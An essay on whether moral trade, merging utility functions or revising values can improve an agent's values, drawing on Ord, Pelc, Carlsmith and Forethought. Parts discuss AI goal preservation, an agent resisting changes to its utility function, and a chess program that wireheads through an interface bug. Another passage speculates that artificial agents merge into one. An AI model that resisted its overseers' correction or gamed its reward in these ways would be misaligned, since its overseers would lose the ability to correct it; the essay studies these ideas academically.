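# Can Moral Trade and Averaging Values with Others Improve One's Own Values?

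## What it could mean to improve one's own values

Agents with different values can combine them through moral trade, by merging their values, or by revising their own values in light of other people's. An agent here is anything that makes choices in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an organisation or possibly a machine. Some writers hold that combining values with others helps an agent serve its existing values better or acquire better ones, and a few extend the idea to agents elsewhere in the universe that it can never meet. Critics reply that such combinations dilute the original values or favour whoever bargains hardest. Part of the disagreement is verbal, since people mean several different things by an improvement in someone's values.

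### Values, utility functions and Pareto improvements

An agent's values are the things it cares about for their own sake, not only as a means to something else. Suppose Nora and Tom rent adjoining allotments. Nora cares about wild birds, and Tom cares about feeding the families who use the local food bank. Both want good spades, but only as a means, so spades are not among their values.

Nora's plot is dry and sunny, and she leaves it wild; 2 pairs of birds nest there each spring. Tom's plot is damp, with a thick hedge, and he plants vegetables, which yield 20 boxes a year. A utility function is a numerical summary of an agent's values that assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Nora's might simply be the number of nesting pairs, and Tom's the number of boxes. Their scales have nothing in common, so the fact that Tom's number is ten times Nora's does not mean that he is doing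 ten times as well. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, use an equally bare case, a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence and depends on nothing else. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.)

Now suppose the neighbours agree to garden differently. Nora plants her sunny plot for the food bank, and it yields 50 boxes. Tom lets his damp plot grow wild, and 5 pairs of birds nest there. The number of nesting pairs, which Nora cares about, rises from 2 to 5, and the number of boxes, which Tom cares about, rises from 20 to 50. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that is better by at least one party's values and worse by nobody's. Whether a change qualifies depends on who counts as a party. If a third gardener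 loathes weeds and the neighbours must count her too, the same swap may no longer qualify.

### Four senses of "improve"

The swap raised the fulfilment of Nora's values, meaning how well the world goes according to a fixed set of values. She cares about the same things as before, and the world now contains more of them.

Improving one's values might instead mean bringing them closer to a moral truth that doesn't depend on what one happens to value. Suppose it is a fact that hungry families matter more than birds. Then Nora's values would improve if she came to care more about feeding families, even if the number of birds fell as a result.

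A third possibility is that Nora's values improve when they move closer to her idealised values, the ones she would hold if she were better informed and had reflected in a way she endorses. Perhaps she would care about both birds and families if she spent a month at the food bank and thought hard about it. A shift towards caring about both would then be an improvement. If she would care only about birds after that month, the same shift would take her further from her idealised values, whatever the moral truth may be.

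Finally, holding certain values can have better effects than holding others. Suppose Nora talks of nothing but birds, and the allotment committee, tired of her, clears her plot every April. If she cared less about birds, the committee would leave her plot alone and she would see more birds. Her milder values could have these better effects without being truer or more reflective. Whether the effects count as better may depend on whether we judge them by Nora's present values, Tom's, or everyone's together.

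### Trade, merger and revision

A trade changes what people do without changing what they value. The allotment swap is a trade, and it is a moral trade if each neighbour accepts it because he or she thinks the result is morally better. If Tom moves away, Nora will let her plot run wild again, because her values haven't changed.

In a merger, the parties replace their separate values with one joint utility function, which they all then pursue. Nora and Tom might agree on weights of 10 points for every nesting pair and 1 point for every box. The old arrangement scores 10 × 2 + 20 = 40 points and the swap scores 10 × 5 + 50 = 100, so at first the merged neighbours garden just as the trading neighbours did. This can change when circumstances do. Suppose Tom finds a way to drain the damp plot, so that it would yield 80 boxes. Planting both plots now gives 130 boxes and no birds, for 130 points,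 and no other plan scores as high. The merged Nora helps to dig the drains, although this outcome scores zero on her old utility function. If she had only traded, her worst outcome would be to take back her own plot and its 2 nesting pairs.

Miller and colleagues imagine a similar merger between a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make thumbtacks. Each rewrites itself to give the two products equal weight, because it expects the alliance to make more of its original product.

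Revision moves one agent's values towards those of other people. For example, Nora might listen to Tom and come to care about hungry families herself. Tom need not change in return, or even notice. She may be moved by an argument he gave, respect for his judgement, or habit. In a merger, by contrast, all parties agree to be bound by the same function.

Some operations cannot bring about some kinds of improvement at all:

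| | Same values better fulfilled | Closer to a moral truth | Closer to one's idealised values | Better effects of holding the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Possible, and its usual purpose | Impossible: the values stay put | Impossible: the values stay put | Possible: the same values now lead to other actions |
| Merger | Possible, by each party's old values | Possible if there is such a truth and the joint function lies nearer to it | Possible if one's idealised self would also give the others' concerns weight | Possible |
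| Revision | Possible by the old values, but only as a by-product | Possible if there is such a truth and the change goes towards it | Possible if reflection would have led the same way | Possible |

So a trade, however profitable, does not change how true or well considered the traders' values are. It may start a conversation that changes someone's mind, but the change then comes from the conversation rather than the trade itself.

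The fulfilment column can also mislead. After a complete conversion to Tom's cause, Nora might look at 130 boxes of vegetables and conclude that her values had been fulfilled very well. That would be true of her new values, but the year went very badly by the values she started with. Someone deciding whether to change their values therefore has to choose which set to judge the outcome by.

### Why an agent normally refuses

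Suppose a hypnotist offers to make Nora care only about boxes of vegetables. Afterwards she would plant her plot, harvest 50 boxes and be delighted. But she has to decide beforehand, while she still cares about birds, and she expects 2 pairs of them if she declines and none if she accepts. So she declines. If U is her present utility function and U′ the proposed one, she compares the U she can expect if she keeps U with the U she can expect if she adopts U′, regardless of how high U′ would be.

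This is the goal-preservation argument. Omohundro (2008) made it about artificial agents in *The basic AI drives*, and expected almost all of them to protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restricts it to final goals, which are values in the sense used here, because an intelligent agent will constantly drop and replace its subgoals as it learns. Miller and colleagues explain the argument with their paperclip machine. If the machine considers switching to thumbtacks, it needs a criterion for choosing between the two goals, and since it has not switched yet, its only criterion is the number of paperclips.

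Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument as theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each step in their model, an agent acts on the world and may also choose the utility function it will act on next. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and future utility is discounted by a factor γ per step. How the agent changes its utility function, if at all, depends on how it values the future.

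Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent that can modify themselves. A hedonistic agent scores every future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It does best by adopting a function that always returns 1, which gives the highest possible total, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if the discount factor γ is 0.9. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface, sets its own utility to a constant 1 and then has no reason to play chess. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function but predicts it as though modifying itself would not affect its later choices. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself and may wreck itself by accident. A realistic agent also scores the future by its present function, but it foresees that a changed self would act differently. Everitt and colleagues prove that if this agent starts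 with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also choose optimally by the original utility function. A realistic chess program may therefore rewrite itself to compute faster, but not in a way that makes it play worse.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that such an agent will not change its utility function, but the proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption, so their result also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

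### What the argument assumes

Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since it follows mostly from the assumptions. The agent must foresee how a change of values would affect its conduct, and it must judge the result by its current values. The technical setup also assumes that what the agent observes of the world does not depend on what it has done to itself, and that its utility function takes no account of which utility function it has. These last two assumptions exclude cases where other people reward an agent for a change they can see, or where an agent simply wants to become more compassionate. Bostrom lists both kinds of case among the exceptions.

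The argument also applies only to agents whose values are definite enough to defend. Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. If so, some apparent changes in a person's values are only corrections to their beliefs about values they already had. But values can also really change. For example, a person who decides to have a child may predict that they will love the child for its own sake, even though they don't much like children when they decide.

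Another objection concerns the requirement to judge by present values. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality about means does not require an agent to keep its goals. Such rationality forbids an agent to neglect the means to a goal it has. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never does this, because by the time it fails to pursue the goal, it no longer has it. In a discussion of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, a critic replied with a simplified version of one of the paper's cases. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. She does not press it. The critic argues that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and knowingly gives up something it requires.

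Another participant in the discussion described the issue as a choice between two sums. An agent that maximises Σ V₀(sₜ) uses its present values V₀ to judge the state of the world sₜ at every future time t, so it has reason to protect those values. An agent that maximises Σ Vₜ(sₜ) judges each state by the values it will hold at that time, so it would like to acquire values that are easy to satisfy. The second agent closely resembles the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues. Southan, however, denies that the paper's argument concerns hedonistic agents, and claims only that an agent that drops its goal makes no error.

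The critics seem right about Nora, because she wants birds to nest next year whether or not she still cares about it then. Southan, Ward and Semler have a better case for goals that resemble appetites. For example, someone who wants cake only when hungry for it loses nothing if the hunger goes away.

Even if all its assumptions are granted, the argument for goal preservation shows only that an agent that changes its values will normally see its present values less well fulfilled. It doesn't show whether those present values are true, or whether the agent would hold them on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes whether an agent ought to have some attitude from whether the attitude coheres with her other attitudes, and goal preservation is a matter of coherence. The argument also leaves open whether holding different values would have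 better effects, unless those effects are judged by the agent's present values. By that standard, the agent should change its values if and only if it expects the change to fulfill its present values better.

### Whether values can be mistaken at all

If an agent's values are mistaken, protecting them from change preserves the mistake. Whether values can be mistaken is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about.

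Moral realists hold that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, Nora could be consistent, well informed and content, and still care about the wrong things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, replying to comments on his essay *On the limits of idealized values*, separates two forms of realism. Internalist realists think that a person's idealised attitudes always converge on the independent moral truth. Externalist realists think that somebody could reflect perfectly and still miss what matters.

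Neither form guarantees that a capable agent will correct its own values. Bostrom points out that even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be flawless at choosing means to its ends and still lack the faculty needed to understand those facts.

Anti-realists deny that there are such facts, so on their view the moral-truth column of the table is empty. Carlsmith leans this way. He argues that robust realism requires more metaphysics than the evidence supports, and that its defenders cannot explain why people's moral beliefs should match these facts. One commenter thought the lack of an explanation was weak evidence against robust realism, since people may not have found it yet.

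Even if anti-realism is true, people can go wrong in ways that don't depend on moral facts. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but falsely believes that it has feelings, when it is actually a simple robot. In another, Francene has preferences that she can't all follow at once. She prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she pays to exchange her holiday tickets until she is back where she started.

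The view that Carlsmith calls idealising subjectivism allows for more. It holds that something is valuable relative to an agent if, and because, the agent would favour it after some process of idealisation. That hypothetical reflection makes the thing valuable for the agent, rather than revealing a value it already had. Denny, another of Carlsmith's characters, is about to buy a grand piano with money that he knows could save several lives, but he would give the money away if he pictured those lives vividly. On this view, his inclination to buy the piano can be a mistake relative to him, even though he has the facts right. Philosophers disagree about which process of idealisation should count, and Carlsmith doubts that any of them supplies an authoritative standard. The view also implies that Nora would be making no mistake if she reflected fully and still cared for nothing but birds. Carlsmith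 accepts that the same must hold for at least some coherent agents with much worse aims.

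## Moral trade between people who keep their own values

People can trade over their moral differences without first settling whose values, if anyone's, are mistaken. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Moral Trade* (2015), points out that ordinary trade can arise from differences in taste or belief. Two children swap packed lunches because their tastes differ, and people often trade shares because they disagree about what the shares will be worth. So moral trade is possible whether moral views are more like tastes or more like beliefs.

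### Victoria and Paul

Ord's main example concerns two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering in the meat industry. She also cares about global poverty, though much less, and gives about $100 a year to charities that fight it. Paul gives 10% of his income to such charities. He doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat most of the time because he finds it slightly more convenient.

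Paul agrees to become a vegetarian, and in exchange Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the deal at any time, and once a year they ask each other how they are keeping up. Paul gives up a convenience, and several hundred dollars more go to the poor each year. Victoria gives up a modest sum and roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, since there are now two vegetarians instead of one. Neither would have made the sacrifice for the other's cause alone. Both keep their own values and think the world is better for the deal, Paul because of the money and Victoria mostly because of the animals.

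Ord defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in moral views. This includes mixed cases, such as Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat, where only she thinks the result is morally better. He calls a trade pure if both parties think this, as in the trade above and the allotment swap.

Ord shows which trades are possible by plotting two parties' options on a graph. The height of a point is how good the option is on the first party's moral view, and its distance to the right is how good it is on the second's. One point is the default, which is what happens if they do not trade. Both will freely accept an option only if it lies above and to the right of the default, and their bargaining decides which of those options they get.

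Sometimes there are no such options. Suppose two friends each plan to spend Sunday afternoon on their own good cause, and each values that afternoon at 5 points. If they worked together on one cause, the friend who favours it would value the afternoon at 12 points and the other at 4. Neither will join the other, since whoever did so would lose 1 point. Ord suggests tossing a coin. Each friend then has an even chance of 12 or 4, which is worth 8 on average, and both prefer that to 5. They could also take turns if the opportunity comes every week. Or they could work together on one cause, and the friend who favours it could redirect some of the year's donations to a charity the other chooses.

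### Donors who cancel each other out

People who hold opposite views on an issue can still trade if they agree about something else. In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity that is fighting a bill, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity that supports it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will cancel out. Rebecca and Christopher both like the development charity Oxfam, so they agree to give their money to Oxfam instead. Each would rather have spent their own $1,000 on the campaign, but prefers $2,000 for Oxfam to $1,000 for each side of the bill.

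The deal can work even if the planned donations are unequal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he and Rebecca could each redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, leaving $9,000 for gun control. It can also work if they disagree about which campaign is more effective. Suppose each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca then thinks that $1,000 to each campaign has the same effect as $500 to hers alone. She should still accept the deal if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign, and the same goes for Christopher.

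People have tried to set up markets of this kind. Around the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched Ralph Nader supporters in closely contested states with Al Gore supporters in safe states so they could swap votes. Each swap gave Gore a vote where it might matter and left Nader's national total unchanged, which was important to Nader because he needed 5% of the vote to qualify for federal funding. In 2012 a website called Repledge offered to match donations to the two main parties and send the matched sums to charities, but it never carried out a trade. Ord reports that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the founder's request for legal advice, and presumes that legal doubts ended the project. But the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), writes that the commission eventually approved the platform and that its founder lacked the money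 to run it.

### Whether the other would have done it anyway

A moral trader has to trust that the other party will keep the bargain, which Ord calls factual trust. Victoria, for example, cannot watch Paul's every meal. Pelc's model of a deal between donors to rival political parties shows how strong the temptation to cheat can be. Each donor has $100 to give to a party or to the conservation of public parks. A donor values a dollar to her own party at γ, a dollar to the other party at −γ, and a dollar to the parks at α. If both give to their parties, she gets 100γ − 100γ = 0. If both give to the parks, she gets 200α. But if she breaks her word and the other donor keeps his, she gets 100γ + 100α, which is more than 200α whenever she cares more about her party than about parks. With γ = 1 and α = 0.3, honest trade gives her 60, cheating gives her 130, and being cheated gives her −70.

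This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Ord proposes the usual remedies. The parties can show each other receipts, renew the deal each year so that anyone who cheats loses future trades, or give a third party a deposit, which they forfeit if they break the deal.

None of these remedies helps with what Ord calls counterfactual trust, the confidence that the other party would have acted differently without the deal. Suppose Rebecca had meant to give her $1,000 to Oxfam all along. Without the deal, Christopher's $1,000 would have gone to gun control unopposed, and Oxfam would have received Rebecca's $1,000. With the deal, Oxfam gets $2,000 and gun control gets nothing. Christopher has given up $1,000 for his campaign to get Oxfam an extra $1,000, which he considers a loss, even though Rebecca kept every promise.

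Jeff Kaufman, in *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), observes that buyers seldom face this problem in ordinary trade, because nobody suspects that a shop would have given its milk away anyway. The main exception he sees is extortion. He also worries that a thriving moral market would create bad incentives. For example, people might eat meat just so they could sell a promise to stop. Ord accepts that such behaviour could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas. He doubts that it could make things worse overall, because people who believed their offers did harm would stop making them. But they may not stop, because a single offer can be worthwhile for the person who makes it even if it slightly increases everyone's incentive to misbehave and the resulting harm falls mostly on others who share her cause.

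Traders may also pretend to be more extreme than they are. Pelc argues that each side has a reason to overstate its commitment, so that the other side thinks it is getting a better moral deal. In his own formula, however, a donor gains because $100 no longer reaches the other party, regardless of how strongly that party's donor feels. Exaggeration should therefore help mainly when it changes what the trader seems likely to do without a deal, or when the terms are negotiable. Ord imagines a market in which donors state their terms, such as cancelling each dollar against 80 cents pledged to the other side. Someone who overstates her demands in such a market may find nobody to trade with.

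Ord advises keeping deals short, about a year, and trading with friends or people of known character, whose statements about their own intentions carry some weight. This works for Victoria and Paul but is less useful in an anonymous market, where most of the trading would happen.

### Trading away a duty

Many people think they may not trade away some of their duties. Suppose a stranger offers to give up meat for a year if Victoria will eat one steak. She should probably accept if she cares only about animal suffering, but she has to refuse if she thinks that eating meat is wrong for her whatever else it achieves. Ord agrees that a trade cannot require someone to do what they believe is forbidden, but he thinks this leaves many trades open, since nobody in his examples does such a thing.

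Christopher's case is less clear than Ord suggests. If Christopher wants to reduce the harm that guns do, he loses nothing by giving up a donation that Rebecca's would have cancelled. But he might believe he has a duty to stand up for gun control, whether or not he succeeds. He would then be neglecting that duty in order to do good elsewhere, and the amount of money Oxfam receives would not fully answer this objection to the trade.

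Some people may object to moral trade because they care mainly about their own conduct. A vegetarian, for example, could hold that her refusal to eat meat matters far more than anyone else's. Ord replies that if she refuses meat because animals suffer, she must see some value in other people refusing it too. Others may object that Paul's vegetarianism has no moral worth because he does it to get money to the poor rather than out of compassion for animals. Ord answers that Victoria's persuading him may have moral worth even if his vegetarianism has none. He adds that societies routinely give people non-moral reasons to behave well, such as threatening murderers with prison, and few people think these threats are worthless because they don't improve anyone's motives.

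Deontologists, who judge acts by duties rather than by results alone, may make better trading partners than consequentialists. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, a trader should break an agreement if it is unenforceable and her reputation would not suffer. Someone who believes breaking promises is forbidden would keep it.

Another worry is that Christopher might become partly responsible for Rebecca's conduct by trading with her. *Against Market Complicity*, which concerns ordinary markets, rejects the view that trading partners share responsibility for what each other does, because people are not responsible for decisions they have no power to make. This argument would clear Christopher of blame for Rebecca's other donations, but not of responsibility for the terms of the deal, which he chose.

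Ord's reply on behalf of virtue ethics gives a reason to think that moral trade might change people's values. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just things, even if they start for the wrong reasons. In the same way, Paul might become more compassionate towards animals after a few years without meat.

### Would people agree, and would it change them?

Pelc ran two survey experiments on about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The first had 2,244 respondents, recruited to match quotas for party, sex and age. He asked them to imagine that they had $100 for a political cause, that another person had $100 for the opposing cause, and that a mutual friend suggested both give the money to a charity instead. Each respondent had already picked the charity from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and a conservation group. Half the respondents considered a deal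 between Democrats and Republicans, and 86.2% of them accepted. The other half considered a deal between supporters and opponents of abortion rights, and 73% of them accepted.

Pelc also asked for people's main reason to hesitate:

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 305 | 256 |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 136 | 155 |
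| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 160 | 189 |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 44 | 140 |
| None of these | 477 | 382 |
| Total | 1,122 | 1,122 |

Pelc concludes that practical worries mattered more than principled ones. This holds for both party donations and abortion, but the gap is much narrower for abortion. For party donations, 204 people gave one of the two principled reasons and 441 gave one of the two practical ones. For abortion, the figures were 329 and 411. People seem to raise the integrity objection more often when the issue carries more moral weight, as one would expect if they regard some commitments as closer to duties than others.

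Before seeing the deal, some respondents read a short text on how members of Congress trade votes. Pelc expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but the text made them less willing to accept the deal. The effect was stronger among respondents who leaned towards duty-based moral reasoning and disappeared among those who leaned towards judging acts by their consequences. The evidence that consequentialists are generally more open to moral trade is weaker than Pelc's introduction suggests, because the difference was only marginally significant in the first experiment and absent in the second.

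The second experiment took place from 1 to 4 November 2024, in the last days of the campaign. Pelc designed it to make the deal less attractive. He recruited 2,139 people, all Democrats or Republicans, fixed the alternative cause as public parks, and described the other donor at random as either a moderate or a strongly committed partisan. Just over 83% still accepted. Among strong partisans, who are presumably the most likely to donate, 78% accepted, compared with 88% of moderate ones. The other donor's level of commitment made almost no difference, so exaggerating one's commitment would have gained nothing in this one-for-one deal.

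These figures probably overstate how many people would trade in practice. The $100 was imaginary, and many respondents may never have planned to give it to a party. Someone who would rather support a children's hospital sacrifices nothing by agreeing to the deal.

The second experiment also tested whether a completed trade makes people less hostile to the other camp. Pelc asked respondents whether they thought some of the opposing party's points were valid, and whether they would like to do a paid online task with someone like the other donor. Half answered before considering the trade, and half answered after hearing that the other donor had agreed to it. Attitudes were slightly warmer in the second group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pelc concluded that he could not say that completing a trade brings opponents closer together, though he thought a single hypothetical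 deal might be too weak a test. He presented a later version of the paper, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, at a Nuffield College workshop in February 2026. Its abstract also describes two experiments with 4,300 respondents, but concludes that moral trade may itself reduce polarization by fostering tolerance. Tolerating opponents is still far from adopting their values, and the experiments did not test whether people who act on someone else's values for years come to share them, as Aristotle's account would predict for Paul.

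### From doubling to a thousandfold

The gains in Ord's examples are modest, and for some kinds of values there is a ceiling on them. Suppose two people own a galaxy each and have linear values, meaning that twice the resources would produce twice the value. One cares about pleasure and the other about freedom. If each uses their own galaxy as they like, each gets 1 unit of value. The most they could hope for from trade is a way of running both galaxies that is perfect by both standards, and each would then get 2. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay from a research organisation, uses this example to argue that two such traders can at most double their value. A hundredfold gain would require a use of resources that was nearly ideal by a hundred different sets of values at once, and there probably isn't one. (Rebecca and Christopher escape the ceiling only because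 their gifts cancel, so they start from nothing.)

Much larger gains are possible if people also share a value. A moral public good, such as the relief of poverty in distant countries, is something many people value for moral reasons, but not enough for any of them to pay for it alone. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person can spend their galaxy on a private good, such as simulations of themselves, or on a shared good, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Each values their own private good a thousand times as much as the shared good, and doesn't value other people's private goods at all.

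Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and a galaxy spent on the shared good is worth 1 point to everyone. Someone who spends her galaxy on herself gets 1,000 points. If everyone funds the shared good instead, each person gets 1,000,000 points, a thousand times as much by her own unchanged values. In general, if N people each value the private good r times as much as the shared one, switching to the shared good multiplies the value each person gets by N/r. In this example, switching would be a loss with fewer than 1,000 people.

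Forethought also works through a more realistic case with three kinds of good. Person i has the utility function

uᵢ = √xᵢ + 0.025yᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where xᵢ is her spending on basics such as food and shelter, yᵢ is her spending on private luxuries such as simulations of herself, and g is everyone's combined spending on the shared good. The square root means that each extra dollar of basics adds less than the one before. Total wealth is $100 trillion, and the population is 10 billion.

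| | Basics | Private luxuries | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | $100 trillion less $400 | $0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The figures come from comparing how much utility one more dollar adds. A dollar of luxuries always adds 0.025. A dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400, so people who act alone buy $400 of basics and spend the rest on luxuries. If one person gives a dollar to the shared good, it adds only 0.000000000005 to that person's utility. But if all 10 billion people give a dollar, each benefits from $10 billion of the shared good, which adds 0.05. That is twice what a dollar of luxuries adds, so people stop buying luxuries. They also cut their basics to $100, where another dollar of basics adds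 0.05 too.

Coordination changes people's spending much more than it increases their fulfilment. With equal shares and no coordination, each person has $10,000 and gets 20 from basics and 240 from luxuries, for a total of 260. With coordination, each person gets 10 from basics and 495 from the shared good, for a total of 505. Fulfilment a little less than doubles because 10 billion people is only twice the 5 billion at which the shared good becomes worth funding. The thousandfold figure depends on the population being far larger than the ratio between private and shared concern. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

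### Free riders

Each person would do even better if everyone else funded the shared good and she did not. In the million-person example, someone who keeps her galaxy while the rest contribute theirs loses 1 point from the shared good and gains 1,000 from the private one. Everyone has the same incentive, and if everyone acts on it, they each end up back at 1,000 points.

People might try to solve this with an assurance contract, under which they pay only if enough others sign. One confused or stubborn person can block a contract that requires everyone's signature. If the contract requires only 90%, each person hopes that the others will reach the threshold without her. Forethought modelled a one-off contract with a 90% threshold for 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as private goods. In the equilibrium it studied, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the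 contract succeeds about a third of the time. For 100 million people who value the shared good 0.001% as much as private goods, a successful contract would bring each of them $900 worth of benefit for $1, but the probability of success is only 0.001%.

People who can rewrite their own values could also free-ride in a stranger way. Someone who expects such a contract could stop caring about the shared good so that nobody would ask her for money. By her present values this would be a good move, since others would then pay for something she now wants. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would be left to pay. The organisers could insist on including everyone who had ever cared about the good, but they would then be racing the free riders to commit first.

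Forethought therefore prefers taxation by governments that answer to voters, although taxes also take money from people who do not value what that money buys. It hopes researchers will find better voluntary methods. It also suggests that the incentive to free-ride would disappear under evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal to benefit distant agents' values because doing so is evidence that similar agents will benefit one's own.

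### Preferences for which the result fails

Coordination and a wide spread of wealth both favour shared goods in these examples, but the result depends on the shape of people's preferences. Suppose there are 100 units of wealth and each person's utility is √x + √g, where x is their private spending and g is total spending on the shared good, so both kinds of spending have diminishing returns. A single owner would spend 50 on the shared good. Four people with 25 units each would spend a total of only 20 on it if they failed to coordinate, because each still has pressing private wants, but 80 if they coordinated. Spreading wealth therefore helps the shared good in this case only if people also coordinate.

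For some other preferences, spreading wealth reduces shared spending even when people can coordinate. Suppose private spending is worth 1 point per unit up to 1 unit and nothing after that, while each unit of the shared good is worth 0.005 points to each person. A single owner of 1,000 units keeps 1 and gives 999 to the shared good. If a hundred people split the 1,000 units, each keeps 1 and the shared good gets 900. Even if all hundred agreed to give up that last unit, each would lose 1 point and gain only 0.5.

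Some people may devote a fixed fraction of their resources to moral causes, whatever those causes cost. Forethought thinks this fits present behaviour well, since people who learn that a charity is extraordinarily effective rarely give a larger share of their income. If people give this way, neither coordination nor the distribution of wealth changes the share that goes to shared goods. The mechanism also makes no difference if people's values agree completely, because they will fund the same things anyway, or if their values have nothing in common.

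Forethought argues that linear preferences are plausible in a very rich future, where people have already satisfied every want that money can satisfy. But it says it is very uncertain about what people will want by then.

### Trade favours whatever people share

Where the mechanism works, people do less for what only one person values and more for what many people value, even if each of them values it only slightly. In the million-person example, someone who values private goods a thousand times as much as the shared good will put everything into the shared good, as will someone who values private goods only ten times as much. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the shared good is and hardly at all on whether people are fairly selfish or fairly generous.

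What people jointly fund need not be good. Forethought mentions that people might jointly pay for excessive punishment of wrongdoers, and that vast empty nature reserves in space might be worthless. If a million people each had a faint taste for cruelty, coordination could make cruelty their largest expense. Each would find the result a great improvement by her own values, but someone who thinks cruelty is bad would have preferred them to remain selfish and disorganised.

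Trade does not always favour the most widely shared value. Suppose nationalists value a benefit to their nation 100 times as much as a benefit to everyone. A nationalist can join 1 billion compatriots in funding the national cause or 10 billion people in funding the universal one. The national coalition is a tenth of the size, but he values what it buys 100 times as much, so he gains ten times as much from joining it.

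Whether a moral trade improves the world by an outside standard therefore depends on what the traders care about and who else is affected. Ord accepts that a trade can make things worse according to outsiders' views, or according to an objectively correct view that nobody holds. He thinks trades are unlikely to do so on balance, since people's moral views probably cluster near the truth if there is one. Forethought is more guarded, because even if many people give some weight to the truly best use of resources, they may care more about minds like their own. They may then use resources to support happy humans when other kinds of mind could flourish more with the same amount.

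### Partial agreement plus trade

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill place much hope in trade in an earlier essay for Forethought, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They doubt that most people will converge on the correct moral view and act on it, even after long reflection with help from very capable AI. But they think a smaller group might, perhaps as few as one person in a million if power is evenly spread, and that this group could bargain with everyone else.

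Both sides can gain a lot from moral trade if they want different things. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant, familiar utopia, and a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they want. Trade can also work within the same territory. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom could build a society that is both blissful and wise, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good.

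Their argument is weakest for moral views that are linear and give distant resources full weight. People with such views want all the galaxies, and one view's ideal is usually far from another's. Agreement about what matters can make a deal harder. Two people who both think worship is supremely important but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The outcome for a linear view then depends mostly on how many resources its supporters hold before they trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, altruists might make up about one in 100 people with linear preferences.

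Other things could also spoil the outcome. If a few people hold all the power, the correct view may have no supporters among them. A majority could ban something it hardly cares about but a minority values enormously. Threats could destroy much of the value gained through trade, especially if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider partial agreement combined with trade more promising than general agreement, but they do not claim that a very good future is likely. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. The essay's arguments raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

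Later work on moral public goods offers linear views a way around part of this difficulty. People who would gain little by compromising between their separate ideals can gain enormously by funding one they share. This helps less when only a small group holds the correct view. A hybrid good or a division of galaxies can serve a minority's ideal even if nobody else cares about it, but a moral public good needs many people who value it at least a little. If only one person in a million gives the correct view any weight, the other 999,999 will pool their resources for something else.

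## Merging values into one weighted sum

A deal between people who keep their own values has to be monitored for as long as it lasts. Victoria has to ask Paul about his meals every year, because he would still rather eat meat. If they shared one joint utility function, neither would gain by cheating.

### Trade or merge

The computer engineer Wei Dai compares artificial agents with corporations in *trade or merge?* (2008), a post to the SL4 mailing list on advanced technology. Two corporations that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because one side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, which arise because managers and employees have aims of their own.

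Two artificial agents might also avoid agency costs by building a third agent that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it all their information and property. Each would have to check only once, during construction, that the new agent will maximise the agreed function. Dai thinks this is much easier than finding out what program an existing agent is running. He infers that any society of artificial agents may merge voluntarily until a single agent remains.

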